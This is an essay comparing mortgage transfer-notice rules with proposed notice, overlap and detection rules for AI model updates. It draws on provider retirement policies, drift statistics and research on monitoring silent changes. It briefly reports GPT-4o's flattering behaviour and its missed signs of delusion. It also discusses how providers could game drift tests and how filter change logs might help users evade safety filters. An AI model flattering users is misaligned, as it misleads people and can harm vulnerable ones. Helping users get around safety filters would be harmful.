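Mortgage letters may still work better than contract terms, since borrowers need to take only one simple action. National Mortgage News' *Loan onboarding challenges reveal servicing pain points* reports that some consumer advocates say communication during transfers has improved over the past decade, especially since changes to the federal rules. But those changes covered much more than the letters, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the letters themselves.

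### Reasons for a lighter rule

A borrower who dislikes the new servicer has to refinance to leave, while many chatbot subscribers can cancel within a month. Facchini found that providers' contracts give customers a right to leave but no right to a stable model. If leaving is easy, competition may discipline providers without a special rule. But customers can only leave over a change they know about. Easy exit weakens the case for compensation or continued access to the old model, and if anything strengthens the case for notice. The right to leave helps app developers less, because they would have to adapt and retest their products on another company's model, which could also change.

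A more serious objection to copying the mortgage letters is that models can change much more often than payees. A homeowner may get only a few transfer letters over the life of a loan. DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the model name deepseek-chat in nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall, and smaller adjustments are far more common.

Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. They recorded the code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. They found between 37 and 223 different codes per name, and even pinned snapshots produced dozens. OpenAI's service rotates among configurations, so not every new code marks an update, and a new code doesn't necessarily mean a noticeably different answer. Ristea and Mavroudis regard such variation as part of normal maintenance and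 don't assume deception.

Sending users a message about every adjustment would make the few important ones hard to notice. This is a good argument against notifying each user of every change, but a weaker one against a public log, which can hold hundreds of entries without interrupting anyone.

Many model updates improve the product, whereas a servicing transfer rarely benefits the borrower much. The Future Society studied 143 updates by five AI companies from October 2023 to January 2025. On average, updated models were 10.2% more accurate than their initial releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. Those averages don't show whether a model improved at a particular user's task. The Future Society also judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase the risk of large-scale harm, for example by adding new abilities.

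A compulsory waiting period would delay both improvements and urgent repairs. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night to curb its flattery, requiring 15 days' notice would have prolonged the problem by two weeks. Such delays are a reason to allow some notices on the day of the change or soon afterward, but not to omit them, because a developer whose app worked better before the update still needs to know when it happened.

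## Choosing which changes need a notice, and when it must come

The mortgage rule's four-item checklist (payee, payment address, account number and amount due) works because every borrower needs those facts to make the next payment. No short list works as well for an AI product. A provider knows when it has edited the system prompt, but the edit might fix a typo or change every answer. A rule for AI has to use either a trigger that is easy to check or one based on what users notice.

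### Three possible triggers

Abraham and Bucknall would use three triggers together and attach a different duty to each:

- A shift in capability obliges the provider to repeat its full safety evaluation. This covers a large enough change in benchmark scores, a significant change in what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, and any dangerous ability the model did not have before.
- Measured drift in behavior obliges the provider to update its documentation. The provider sends a large, fixed set of prompts to both versions and checks whether the answers have moved by more than a set amount, for example in how often they follow a required format.
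- A change to a listed component obliges the provider to log the change within a fixed time. The list includes system prompts, safety filters, search sources, routing, tools, reasoning effort and tokenizers.

They call their thresholds illustrative and leave open how large a shift should count and how many days a provider should have to make the log entry.

The triggers would have given different results for the changes that providers have confirmed. The entries below are inferences from the providers' own accounts.

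| Change | Shift in capability | Measured drift | Listed component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Probably missed, since OpenAI's tests looked good | Caught only if the test measured flattery | Missed, because the list leaves out the weights |
| Faults in Claude, August 2025 | Probably missed, since nobody knew there was a change to test | Caught if Anthropic kept testing the live service | Probably missed, since nobody meant to change the product |
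| Lower default effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | Uncertain, since Anthropic measured only a slight loss | Probably caught | Caught |
| Limit of 25 words between actions in Claude Code, April 2026 | Missed at first, since weeks of testing found no harm | Caught if the test measured length | Caught |

The component trigger is the closest to the mortgage checklist. A provider can apply it before release without running any tests, and it covers changes whose harm the provider failed to foresee. But the proposed list includes only the parts around the model, so new weights require a notice only if they change a capability or drift score. The GPT-4o update is a good reason to add the weights to the list, and numerical precision belongs there too.

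### What the law counts as a modified model

Two laws already require a test for when a model has changed enough to matter, but neither provides a trigger that would protect users.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself, and in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when that happens. Their indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

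This threshold is easy to calculate, but it settles which company is responsible for a modified model, not whether anyone must tell the users. It also measures the computation used in training rather than how much the model's behavior changes. A new system prompt takes no training, and a short round of training can change a model's manner completely while using a tiny fraction of the original computation. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, the threshold applies mainly to further training and does not address many of the changes that providers make around the model.

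California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes closer to a disclosure rule. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act as passed does not define that phrase, but it requires those developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to explain, in their published safety frameworks, how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

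So each large developer in California writes its own criteria for which changes require a report. Publishing the criteria is better than keeping them private, because outsiders can compare the company's conduct with them. But the decision still depends on the company's own judgment, and OpenAI's judgment failed with the GPT-4o update. The developer also posts the report on a website, and the act does not require it to send anything to users.

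### How much drift is too much

A drift trigger needs a number. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for running AI systems safely and at reasonable cost, offer a simple one. They define drift as the probability that two consecutive versions of a system give different outcomes for the same request. An outcome here is a category, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the case to a person or authorizing an action. In practice, the tester keeps a fixed set of requests, runs it on both versions and calculates:

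drift = requests with different outcomes ÷ requests in the set

Suppose a provider updates its model, and 30 of 1,000 fixed requests now have a different outcome, a drift of 3.0%. Some of this drift may be chance, because a model's output is usually partly random and even an unchanged version will give some different outcomes on a second run. The tester therefore also runs the old version a second time, compares its two runs, and finds that 20 outcomes differ, or 2.0%.

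Only the excess, 1.0 percentage point, could be due to the update. To see whether chance could explain it, the tester calculates the standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically move from one sample of requests to another:

√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 points

The 95% range for the excess drift, about two standard errors either way, is −0.4 to 2.4 points. It includes zero, so the excess is within sampling error. A rule requiring notice whenever raw drift passed 2.5% would have required it here on weak evidence. The threshold should apply to drift in excess of the old version's own variation.

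The result doesn't prove that the model stayed the same. With 10,000 requests and the same percentages (300 against 200), the standard error would fall to about 0.2 points, and the excess would be more than four times the standard error. A provider that wanted to avoid sending notices could run small tests, so a rule based on drift has to set a minimum number of requests as well as a threshold.

The tester can also learn more from the same 1,000 requests by recording which ones changed. The calculation above treats the two counts as independent, but some requests are probably unstable on any version. Suppose 15 requests changed both with the update and on the rerun, leaving 15 that changed only with the update and 5 that changed only on the rerun. If the update had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so it is fair evidence of a real change.

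Even with a good sample, the test can miss changes if it uses the wrong categories. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, and they recommend scoring correctness separately. The flattering version of GPT-4o could have scored close to zero, because it mostly answered the same requests as before, but with worse answers. The average can also hide which subjects the changes affect. Ten extra changes among requests about suicide matter much more than ten among requests for recipes, so the test needs a separate result for the subjects where a mistake does the most harm.

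Drift is a better basis for deciding how prominent a notice should be than for deciding whether to give one. A provider could log every change to a listed component, including the weights, without having to predict its effect. It would also send a direct message if the test showed a real shift in capability or behavior, or if the change affected something the customer had chosen, such as a pinned snapshot or a reasoning setting. If the provider underestimated a change's effect, users might miss a prominent warning, but they would still have a record of the change.

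### Notice before a planned change

Providers already promise advance notice in one situation, which is when they retire a model.

| Service | Minimum notice promised | Recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants and image models, and as little as about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 6 months; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months |
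| Anthropic API | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days; Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google Gemini API | 2 weeks for previews, and 2 weeks before a "latest" alias moves to another model | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days |

The promises are not firm. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down several snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. None of them looks like a preview or a specialized variant, so the six-month minimum seems to apply, but OpenAI gave only three months' notice and did not explain why in the announcement. In the title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a poster complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

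Providers can also change how much notice they promise, whereas a mortgage servicer can't shorten the 15 days required by statute. An older version of Anthropic's retirement policy, *Model Deprecations*, guaranteed at least six months' notice and said each model would stay available until a named date at least a year after launch. The current version, *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days, although it still lists an earliest retirement date for each active model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* did not yet include image models in the three-month group, and OpenAI had just given several of them six months' notice. By November the group included image models, and gpt-image-2 got three months' notice.

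Subscribers get notice of some retirements too. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users 90 days' notice before removing o3 and 30 days' notice before removing GPT-4.5. Google Cloud, which serves businesses, announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out and specifies no minimum notice period.

#### When the old name keeps working

Nearly all these promises are about retiring a model. After Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail with an error message, so even a developer who missed the email finds out at once.

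Google handles some retirements differently. On 8 October 2026, it announced that it had replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for eight weeks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and was automatically routing requests for the old model to the new one. It did the same to Gemini 3.5 Flash that day, and its changelog contains no earlier warning about either. Google's guide to model names had advised most developers to use a specific stable model because such models "usually don't change". A developer who followed that advice and didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name while getting answers from a different model.

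The dated entries name both models, so these were not silent updates in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. But rerouting removes the error message that would have alerted the developer, much as a borrower may not learn about a transfer when the old servicer promptly forwards a misdirected payment. A rule should therefore require earlier and more direct notice when the old name will keep working than when it will stop.

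Google gave more warning later in the year. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's changelog, Google announced on 2 November that it would reroute requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro starting on 1 December, 29 days later. In September it had told developers that it was not retiring the 2.5 models and that they would remain available until further notice.

#### How long is long enough

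A developer switching to a new model has more to do than a borrower redirecting a payment. OpenAI advises running typical requests on both models and comparing the answers, speed and cost before switching. Even a developer who acts promptly may have to do this twice. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for the 2025 snapshot of GPT-5, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

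The notice period should depend on how much work the change causes. Withdrawing a pinned snapshot, or replacing it under the same name, can justify months of notice, because developers chose the snapshot for its stability. Two weeks, which Google promises, is a reasonable minimum for moving an alias, because its users have accepted some change. Requiring the same delay for each edit to a system prompt would slow ordinary improvements too much. For those edits, a log entry on the day of the change, which none of the retirement policies promises, would at least let a developer connect a sudden problem with its probable cause.

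### Urgent safety fixes

The mortgage rule's later, 30-day deadline applies only after events that other people can verify, such as a servicer's bankruptcy, so a servicer can't claim the extra time just because it is in a hurry.

An emergency at an AI provider may not be visible outside the company, so the provider decides for itself whether one exists. OpenAI may retire models faster when "safety or compliance concerns" require it, and Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement with shortened notice if a model has compliance or security issues. Both exceptions are sensible but broad enough to cover a change that a provider would prefer not to announce.

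Under a narrower exception, the provider would have to give its reason for using the exception in the notice, such as a security flaw, active misuse, a risk of physical harm or a legal order. It would also have to record when it learned of the problem, and a regulator could later check that record against the provider's internal messages.

The exception should also allow less time than the mortgage version. A developer whose app has changed has nothing like the 60-day payment protection and needs to know quickly which work to check. OpenAI published its first explanation of ChatGPT's flattery two days after it began repairs, so a short dated entry within two days is realistic. A full account could follow within 30 days.

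For unintended faults, the deadline should run from the day the company confirms the fault, and the notice should give the dates the fault began and was repaired.

### Who tells the person using an app

Both mortgage servicers can write to the borrower directly. When an AI provider changes a model that a developer has built an app on, the provider can't write to the app's customers because it doesn't know who they are. It has to notify the developer, who may not otherwise know about the change, and the developer has to pass the notice on to the customers.

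*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* describes a hypothetical startup whose mental health assistant runs on another company's model. After a routine update, the assistant begins to reflect patients' wishes instead of clinical guidance. Only the startup could warn those patients, and it could do so in time only if the model's provider had warned it first.

The first link works fairly well for developers who buy directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both email customers who are using a model they plan to retire. OpenAI also puts a machine-readable shutdown date in its list of available models, so a developer can set up an automatic alert instead of depending on someone to read the email.

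The link is weaker for developers who buy through a cloud company. Anthropic tells them to check which retirement dates apply to them and not to rely on an email. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they run. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A notice that doesn't specify the platform could therefore be wrong for many of its readers. The company that bills the developer can best send the right date, and its contract with the model's provider should require the provider to supply the information.

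The developer should tell its customers about a model change when its own tests show a meaningful difference in the app, or when customers use the app for something like medical advice or hiring, where they may need to repeat their own checks. Otherwise it should not have to pass on the provider's notice, because customers have nothing to do if the app works as before. This duty can begin only when the developer receives the provider's notice. If the provider sent none, the provider is at fault. If the developer itself decides to switch models, it is the only company that can give notice, and it cannot claim that it didn't know about the change.

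### Overload, gaming and attackers

A broad trigger would produce many notices, but the number looks manageable for a public log. The 143 updates counted by The Future Society average fewer than two a month per company, although the study could include only updates the companies had documented. Google's Gemini API changelog has seven dated entries for September 2026. Developers can cope with a log several times that long if they can filter it by model.

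Deciding which updates warrant a direct message is harder. The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes sorting updates by type to decide how much risk assessment each needs. Updates that expand a model's abilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would need a full assessment, while minor performance improvements could get a simpler one or none. Providers could use the same categories to decide which updates to email users about, but they would need to know in advance which updates are minor. OpenAI would probably have classed the GPT-4o update as minor, so the log should include minor updates too.

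Providers could also game any numerical threshold. Once a company knows which tests count, it can keep those scores steady while the model changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that neither would eliminate the problem. Providers could also split a large change into small updates. The formula that Abbas and colleagues use compares each version only with the one before it, so ten updates that each alter 1% of outcomes could together alter up to 10% without any of them crossing a 2% threshold. Comparing each new version with the last one users received notice of would solve this.

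A harder objection is that describing changes to safety filters would help people get around them. An entry listing the phrases a filter now blocks would show people how to rephrase their requests. But users don't need that much detail. Without describing the rule, a provider could log the date it changed the filter for cybersecurity requests and note that some legitimate requests may now fail. It could even withhold the subject until the repair is complete. An attacker would learn little from such an entry, since a blocked request already shows that the filter has changed. Honest users would gain more, because they would otherwise waste time looking for their own error.

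The argument for secrecy is stronger when a provider loosens a filter, because announcing the change might prompt people to try requests that used to fail. But this is the change that a school or the maker of a children's app most needs to know about. The provider could tell its business customers privately and publish the entry later.

### A model notice

An AI notice should include more than the CFPB's sample transfer letter does, because the new version may behave differently in ways the provider can only partly describe. It should name both versions, list what the new one is known to do worse as well as what it does better, and identify the settings developers should check. Google did the last of these well in December 2026. According to Releasebot, the company warned developers that the replacement for Gemini 4 Argon may reason more on complex tasks, which can increase costs and delays,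 and told them to review their limits on output length and waiting time.

A notice to developers about an invented model, Harbor, could read:

> **Harbor is changing on 15 March 2027**
>
> From that date, requests to the alias "harbor-latest" will go to harbor-2027-03 instead of harbor-2026-09. The model's weights and default reasoning effort are changing. Its safety filters, price and usage limits are not.
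>
> **Known effects:** Harbor is more accurate at arithmetic and slightly less reliable at following long formatting instructions. In a test of 10,000 fixed requests, 3% had a different outcome after the change. When the old version ran twice, 2% differed.
>
> **What to do:** Test harbor-2027-03 now under its own name. Check any feature that depends on a fixed output format. To stay on the old version, request harbor-2026-09, which remains available until 15 September 2027.
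>
> **Where this applies:** The Harbor API only. Customers of cloud platforms should use the date their platform gives them.
>
> **If your app serves the public:** Tell your customers if your tests show a difference that affects them.
>
> Questions and reports of problems: changes@harbor.example

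## Protecting people who rely on the old version

Even after a clear notice, developers need access to the old model while they test the new one. The mortgage rule supplements its notices with the 60-day payment protection, but an AI provider has no late fee to cancel when a new model gives a worse answer. The nearest equivalent is to keep the old version running while people adjust. OpenAI and DeepSeek each decided to withdraw a model with little or no overlap, then reversed the decision within days.

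### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, o3 and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that there was no transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and existing GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

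Some people had come to depend on the older model's manner. Willison quotes a user who relied on it for creative work and roleplay and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression.

Part of the disappointment arose because the software that chose which GPT-5 model should answer broke down for part of launch day. Willison (2025) reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". If GPT-4o had stayed available alongside GPT-5, people could have gone back to it until OpenAI repaired the fault.

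On 8 August, Altman said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025) reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, conceded it was a miss not to offer GPT-4o "at least in the interim".

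On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave the promised notice, announcing that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The 15 days' notice equals the minimum for mortgage servicing transfers, but users got no equivalent of the payment protection. Subscribers had already had six months since August to find a replacement, though they didn't know when GPT-4o would be removed.

OpenAI said its newer models had more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If the 0.1% counts free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the share among paying subscribers was higher.

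Organizations could keep GPT-4o longer, until 3 April, in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI said it had shaped GPT-5.1 with subscribers' feedback, but those who switched to it soon had to switch again. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o.

### DeepSeek's four days

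On 9 September 2026, DeepSeek announced that requests for V4 Pro, its flagship, would go to the new V4.1 Flash until V4.1 Pro was ready, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash the next day and scheduled the switch for 14 September. V4 Pro had been out of preview for only a month.

Customers would have paid V4.1 Flash's lower price and, according to DeepSeek, had a better model. In an email that lionkor posted to a discussion site, DeepSeek told customers that V4.1 Flash had "comprehensively surpassed" V4 Pro on all key metrics (lionkor, 2026, *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*).

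The scores in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) mostly support that. V4.1 Flash scored 90.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, up from V4 Pro's 87.9. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 36.8 without tools, down from V4 Pro's 42.7. Even on the text-only questions, V4.1 Flash scored only 39.1. A firm that used V4 Pro to answer difficult questions from its own knowledge had reason to test V4.1 Flash before switching.

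Developers objected for more practical reasons too. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) describes a developer of educational software who has to repeat the content safety review after every model change because each model follows the safety instructions differently.

On 11 September, DeepSeek canceled its planned rerouting of V4 Pro, saying this was "in response to user demand". The model stayed available at its existing price, and DeepSeek promised further notice of any change. DeepSeek left the canceled plan in a copy of the announcement in its developer documentation (DeepSeek, 2026).

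Users of the smaller V4 Flash fared worse. DeepSeek rerouted their requests, but it retired the model on 10 September, the day its successor came out, and the change log contains no earlier warning. DeepSeek had given three months' notice in April before discontinuing two older model names, so it chose to give less in September.

### How much time a firm needs

Suppose a firm needs 15 days to retest a workflow built on the old model, and starts on the day it hears of the change. The time it has to work without a tested model is:

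uncovered days = days needed for retesting − days the old version remains available

A negative result counts as zero.

| Situation | Old version remains available | Uncovered days |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, as retired | 0 days | 15 |
| V4 Pro, as first planned | 4 days | 11 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2026 | 15 days | 0 |
| A 60-day overlap | 60 days | 0 |

On each uncovered day, the firm has to use a model it hasn't finished testing or stop the work. The GPT-4o row leaves no room for a weekend, a failed test or an employee who reads the announcement a day late. With a 60-day overlap, the firm would have 45 days left after testing to rewrite prompts, or to find another model if the new one is unsuitable.

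### When a more accurate model causes more mistakes

Retesting can matter even when the new model is better overall, because people learn where the old one tends to fail. Suppose an AI tool reads 100 invoices a day and gets 90 right. Its 10 errors are all on handwritten invoices, so the staff check every handwritten invoice and no mistake gets through. After an update, the tool gets 95 right, including all the handwritten ones, but its five errors are now on typed invoices, which nobody checks, so five mistakes a day reach the accounts.

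In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019), people learned from experience when to trust an AI system's advice. A more accurate update could still make the person and the system perform worse together if it introduced errors where the person had learned to trust the system. The researchers measured compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. For the invoices, that is 85 of 90, or about 94%.

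More recent work has found the same pattern in language models' answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which updates improved the average score but made the model worse at some individual tasks. Researchers call such cases negative flips. Finding them doesn't show how many of the new errors users would catch.

A notice that the tool is "more accurate" could make matters worse by leading the invoice staff to relax their checks. They need to find out where the new errors are, and the easiest way is to run both versions on the same invoices for a while and compare the results.

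### Testing before accepting an update

Chishti and colleagues proposed a more systematic version of that comparison in April 2026. An app developer would first write a "production contract," a list of measurable requirements for the model. The developer would then group test prompts by the kind of harm a failure could cause and score each group separately. If any group fell short of the contract, a "compatibility gate" would hold back the update for review.

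In their example, the gate for a coding assistant might require more than 95% of its database code to pass a set of tests, all of its structured data to follow the right format, and none of its code to break a security rule. An excellent result on database code couldn't make up for a security failure.

Researchers tested the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for database queries and for checking users' identities stayed stable across models, but output in JSON, a format that other software reads, changed more. One model wrapped its answers in an extra layer of data, which a person would hardly notice but which could stop a program from reading them.

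In another case, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change to the service, but the failure may have been chance, because they also saw identical prompts produce passing code on one run and failing code on another.

Three to five runs are too few to settle such questions. A model that fails a task 10% of the time will pass all five runs about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With 30 runs, the developer would see at least one failure about 96% of the time, but testing on that scale costs money. Chishti and colleagues also acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet has a good way to tell whether a set of prompts covers enough.

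The proposal also depends on the old version staying available, which the developer doesn't control. Without the old version, a gate can't hold back an update. For a developer using V4 Flash on 10 September, a gate could have reported a problem but not prevented it.

### What each protection costs

Pinning is the easiest protection for a developer to use, because it requires no action when an alias moves. A developer who pins misses improvements and may also pay more, since V4 Pro's output at peak hours costs 27 yuan per million tokens (the units of text a model processes), while the newer Flash model's costs 8. Pinning works only if the provider serves the model the developer names. Under DeepSeek's original plan, a developer who asked for V4 Pro by name would have received V4.1 Flash.

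An overlap can also cover chatbot subscribers, who can't pin a snapshot. The value of an overlap depends on which version people get by default. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that an administrator must turn on before an organization's members can see older models, so an organization that missed the announcement would move to the new model. When a developer has requested a model by name, the old version should remain the default throughout the overlap. For a chatbot with millions of casual users, it seems enough to move everyone and provide a clear menu option for switching back.

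Rollback on request would help people who discover a problem only after they have switched. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, but only after a public protest, which a small firm with an unusual problem couldn't organize. OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but this also helps large customers most. An old model costs a provider little to store but a lot to run for a handful of people. The provider could reduce the expense by running it for a few hours a day, which would be enough for a firm comparing results but not for one serving customers around the clock.

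Exporting settings and history takes little effort and makes it easier to rebuild a workflow on another company's product, but it doesn't preserve the model's behavior. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it kept users' conversations and moved their custom GPTs to the closest newer model. Users could still get different answers to the same instructions because the model had changed.

Publishing the weights comes closer to exporting the model itself. DeepSeek has done this for V4.1 Flash, so a customer could keep running that version after DeepSeek stops. Its 552 billion parameters alone would take up 552 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, so most customers would have to pay a hosting company to run it.

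Refunding the unused part of a subscription doesn't repair a workflow that depended on the old model. A subscriber who pays $20 for a 30-day month and loses the model after 10 days would get back $13.33, but a firm that needs 15 days of retesting has costs far above its subscription fee. The refund does not require proof of loss, and neither did Anthropic's reset of usage limits in April 2026. It suits people who paid in advance for a particular model and don't want the product without it.

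### Why providers don't want long overlaps

The strongest practical objection is the cost of computing. A provider must keep enough hardware ready to run an old model even when few people use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that this takes 64 processors at $2 an hour each:

64 × $2 × 24 hours × 60 days = $184,320

A 60-day overlap costs less than $2 per user with 100,000 users, but about $184 per user with 1,000, which is more than many of them pay for the product. Real figures vary widely by model. When Altman restored the older models in August 2025, only subscribers on the expensive Pro plan got GPT-4.5, because it "costs a lot of GPUs", the processors that run AI models.

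A two-month overlap is short enough to limit the expense of running both versions, and a provider can charge users who want the old one for longer. Charging everyone for the overlap would be harder to justify, since the provider chose the date of the change.

Providers also want to offer fewer models, both for their own sake and for their users'. Turley said the reason for removing GPT-4o was simplicity, not cost. Willison agreed that the old menu of models was confusing and that many people had stayed on the default. This is a good reason to make the new model the default, but providers can keep older models behind a setting, as ChatGPT did a few days later.

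Safety faults are a more serious reason. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the campaign to save the model was evidence of the danger, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. That may be right for some users, but people also protest when they lose a tool that works, and someone who misses GPT-4o's fiction writing hasn't necessarily been harmed.

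A sudden removal can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Willison noted that someone who already relies on a model for life advice may find it painful to lose that model without warning. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4o for another six months and gave low use, not safety, as a reason for retiring it. This suggests that OpenAI did not regard the faults as an emergency.

A provider should be able to end an overlap early if the old version is causing serious harm that the provider can't limit in another way. It could often take a smaller step instead, such as restricting the old version to adults or business customers, or adding a safety filter. If it must withdraw the model at once, it can still offer export and refunds.

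### Starting the clock when the user knows

If the overlap between the old and new AI versions ran from the date of the change, as the mortgage protection does, it would fail people who heard about the change late. A firm that needs 15 days to retest would be 5 days short if it learned of the change on day 50 of a 60-day overlap, and would have no time to retest if it learned on day 60.

The 60 days should therefore begin when the provider tells the user. A provider that gives notice two weeks before the change would have to keep the old version available for 46 days after the change. One that gives notice a month after the change would have to keep it available for 90 days, so giving notice early would save the provider money.

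"Told" needs a stricter meaning for AI users than it has in mortgage law, where mailing a notice counts as delivering it. AI providers can meet this stricter standard because their users keep coming back. A chatbot can show the notice the next time a subscriber opens it and record the date. Providers can email developers and attach a warning to each response from the old model, in a form the developers' software can detect. DeepSeek used both a banner and an email in September, according to The AI Downside.

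Giving each user a separate deadline would be expensive if the provider had to keep an old model running for one person who logs in twice a year. A final limit, perhaps 180 days after the change, would prevent that. It would apply only if the provider had sent the notice and tried again after getting no response. Someone who returned after the limit would lose the old version but would still see a dated notice explaining why the answers had changed.

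## Proving that an unannounced change took place

A deadline that starts when the provider tells the user about a change doesn't help a user who is never told. That user first has to show that something changed. A borrower disputing a misdirected payment has a bank record of the amount, date and recipient, but an AI user usually has only an impression. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained that GPT-5.6 had gradually declined on long coding tasks and then suddenly got much worse. The user felt that the model only appeared to think hard, which may be right, but nobody else can check that feeling. The post also mentions what looked like a new cutoff after 25 or 26 minutes, which would be easier to prove because a record of task times would show it.

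Researchers have found ways to get better evidence of a change, but they all require measurements from before it happened, so a user who starts recording after noticing a problem is too late.

### Tracking the first token

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these values to watch for model changes. They repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token back.

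The probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together. The researchers therefore compared averages from two periods:

difference = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

To test whether chance could explain the difference between the two periods, they pooled the readings, split them at random into two groups, and recalculated the difference, repeating this many times. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the real periods do, something behind the API has probably changed.

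They first tried the method on open models that they had altered in known ways, such as by training them further or deleting some of their weights. The method scored the altered model higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time. The figure was 88% for repeating a set of 100 algebra questions and 67% for comparing longer answers.

They then checked 189 endpoints (each is one model as served by one company) from 10 providers every hour for over four months. With hourly checks, a test that is wrong 1% of the time would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint in a year. The researchers therefore flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and also exceeded 1.0. A difference of 1.0 roughly means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of 2.7.

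Even with this strict threshold, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. But most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host such models, so that share partly reflects which endpoints the researchers could monitor. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although smaller changes could have stayed below the threshold.

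### Comparing answers from two dates

Many APIs return only text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to test for a change by comparing two samples of answers. The tester sends the same prompts on two dates, several times each, and measures how similar the answers are, character by character. If the model is the same, answers from different dates should resemble each other as much as answers from the same date do:

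distance = similarity within the first sample + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between the samples

If the average similarity is 0.30 within each sample and 0.25 between them, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10. A shuffling test then shows whether chance could produce a distance that large. In simulations with about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the method typically detected a lower-precision or watermarked model 77% of the time.

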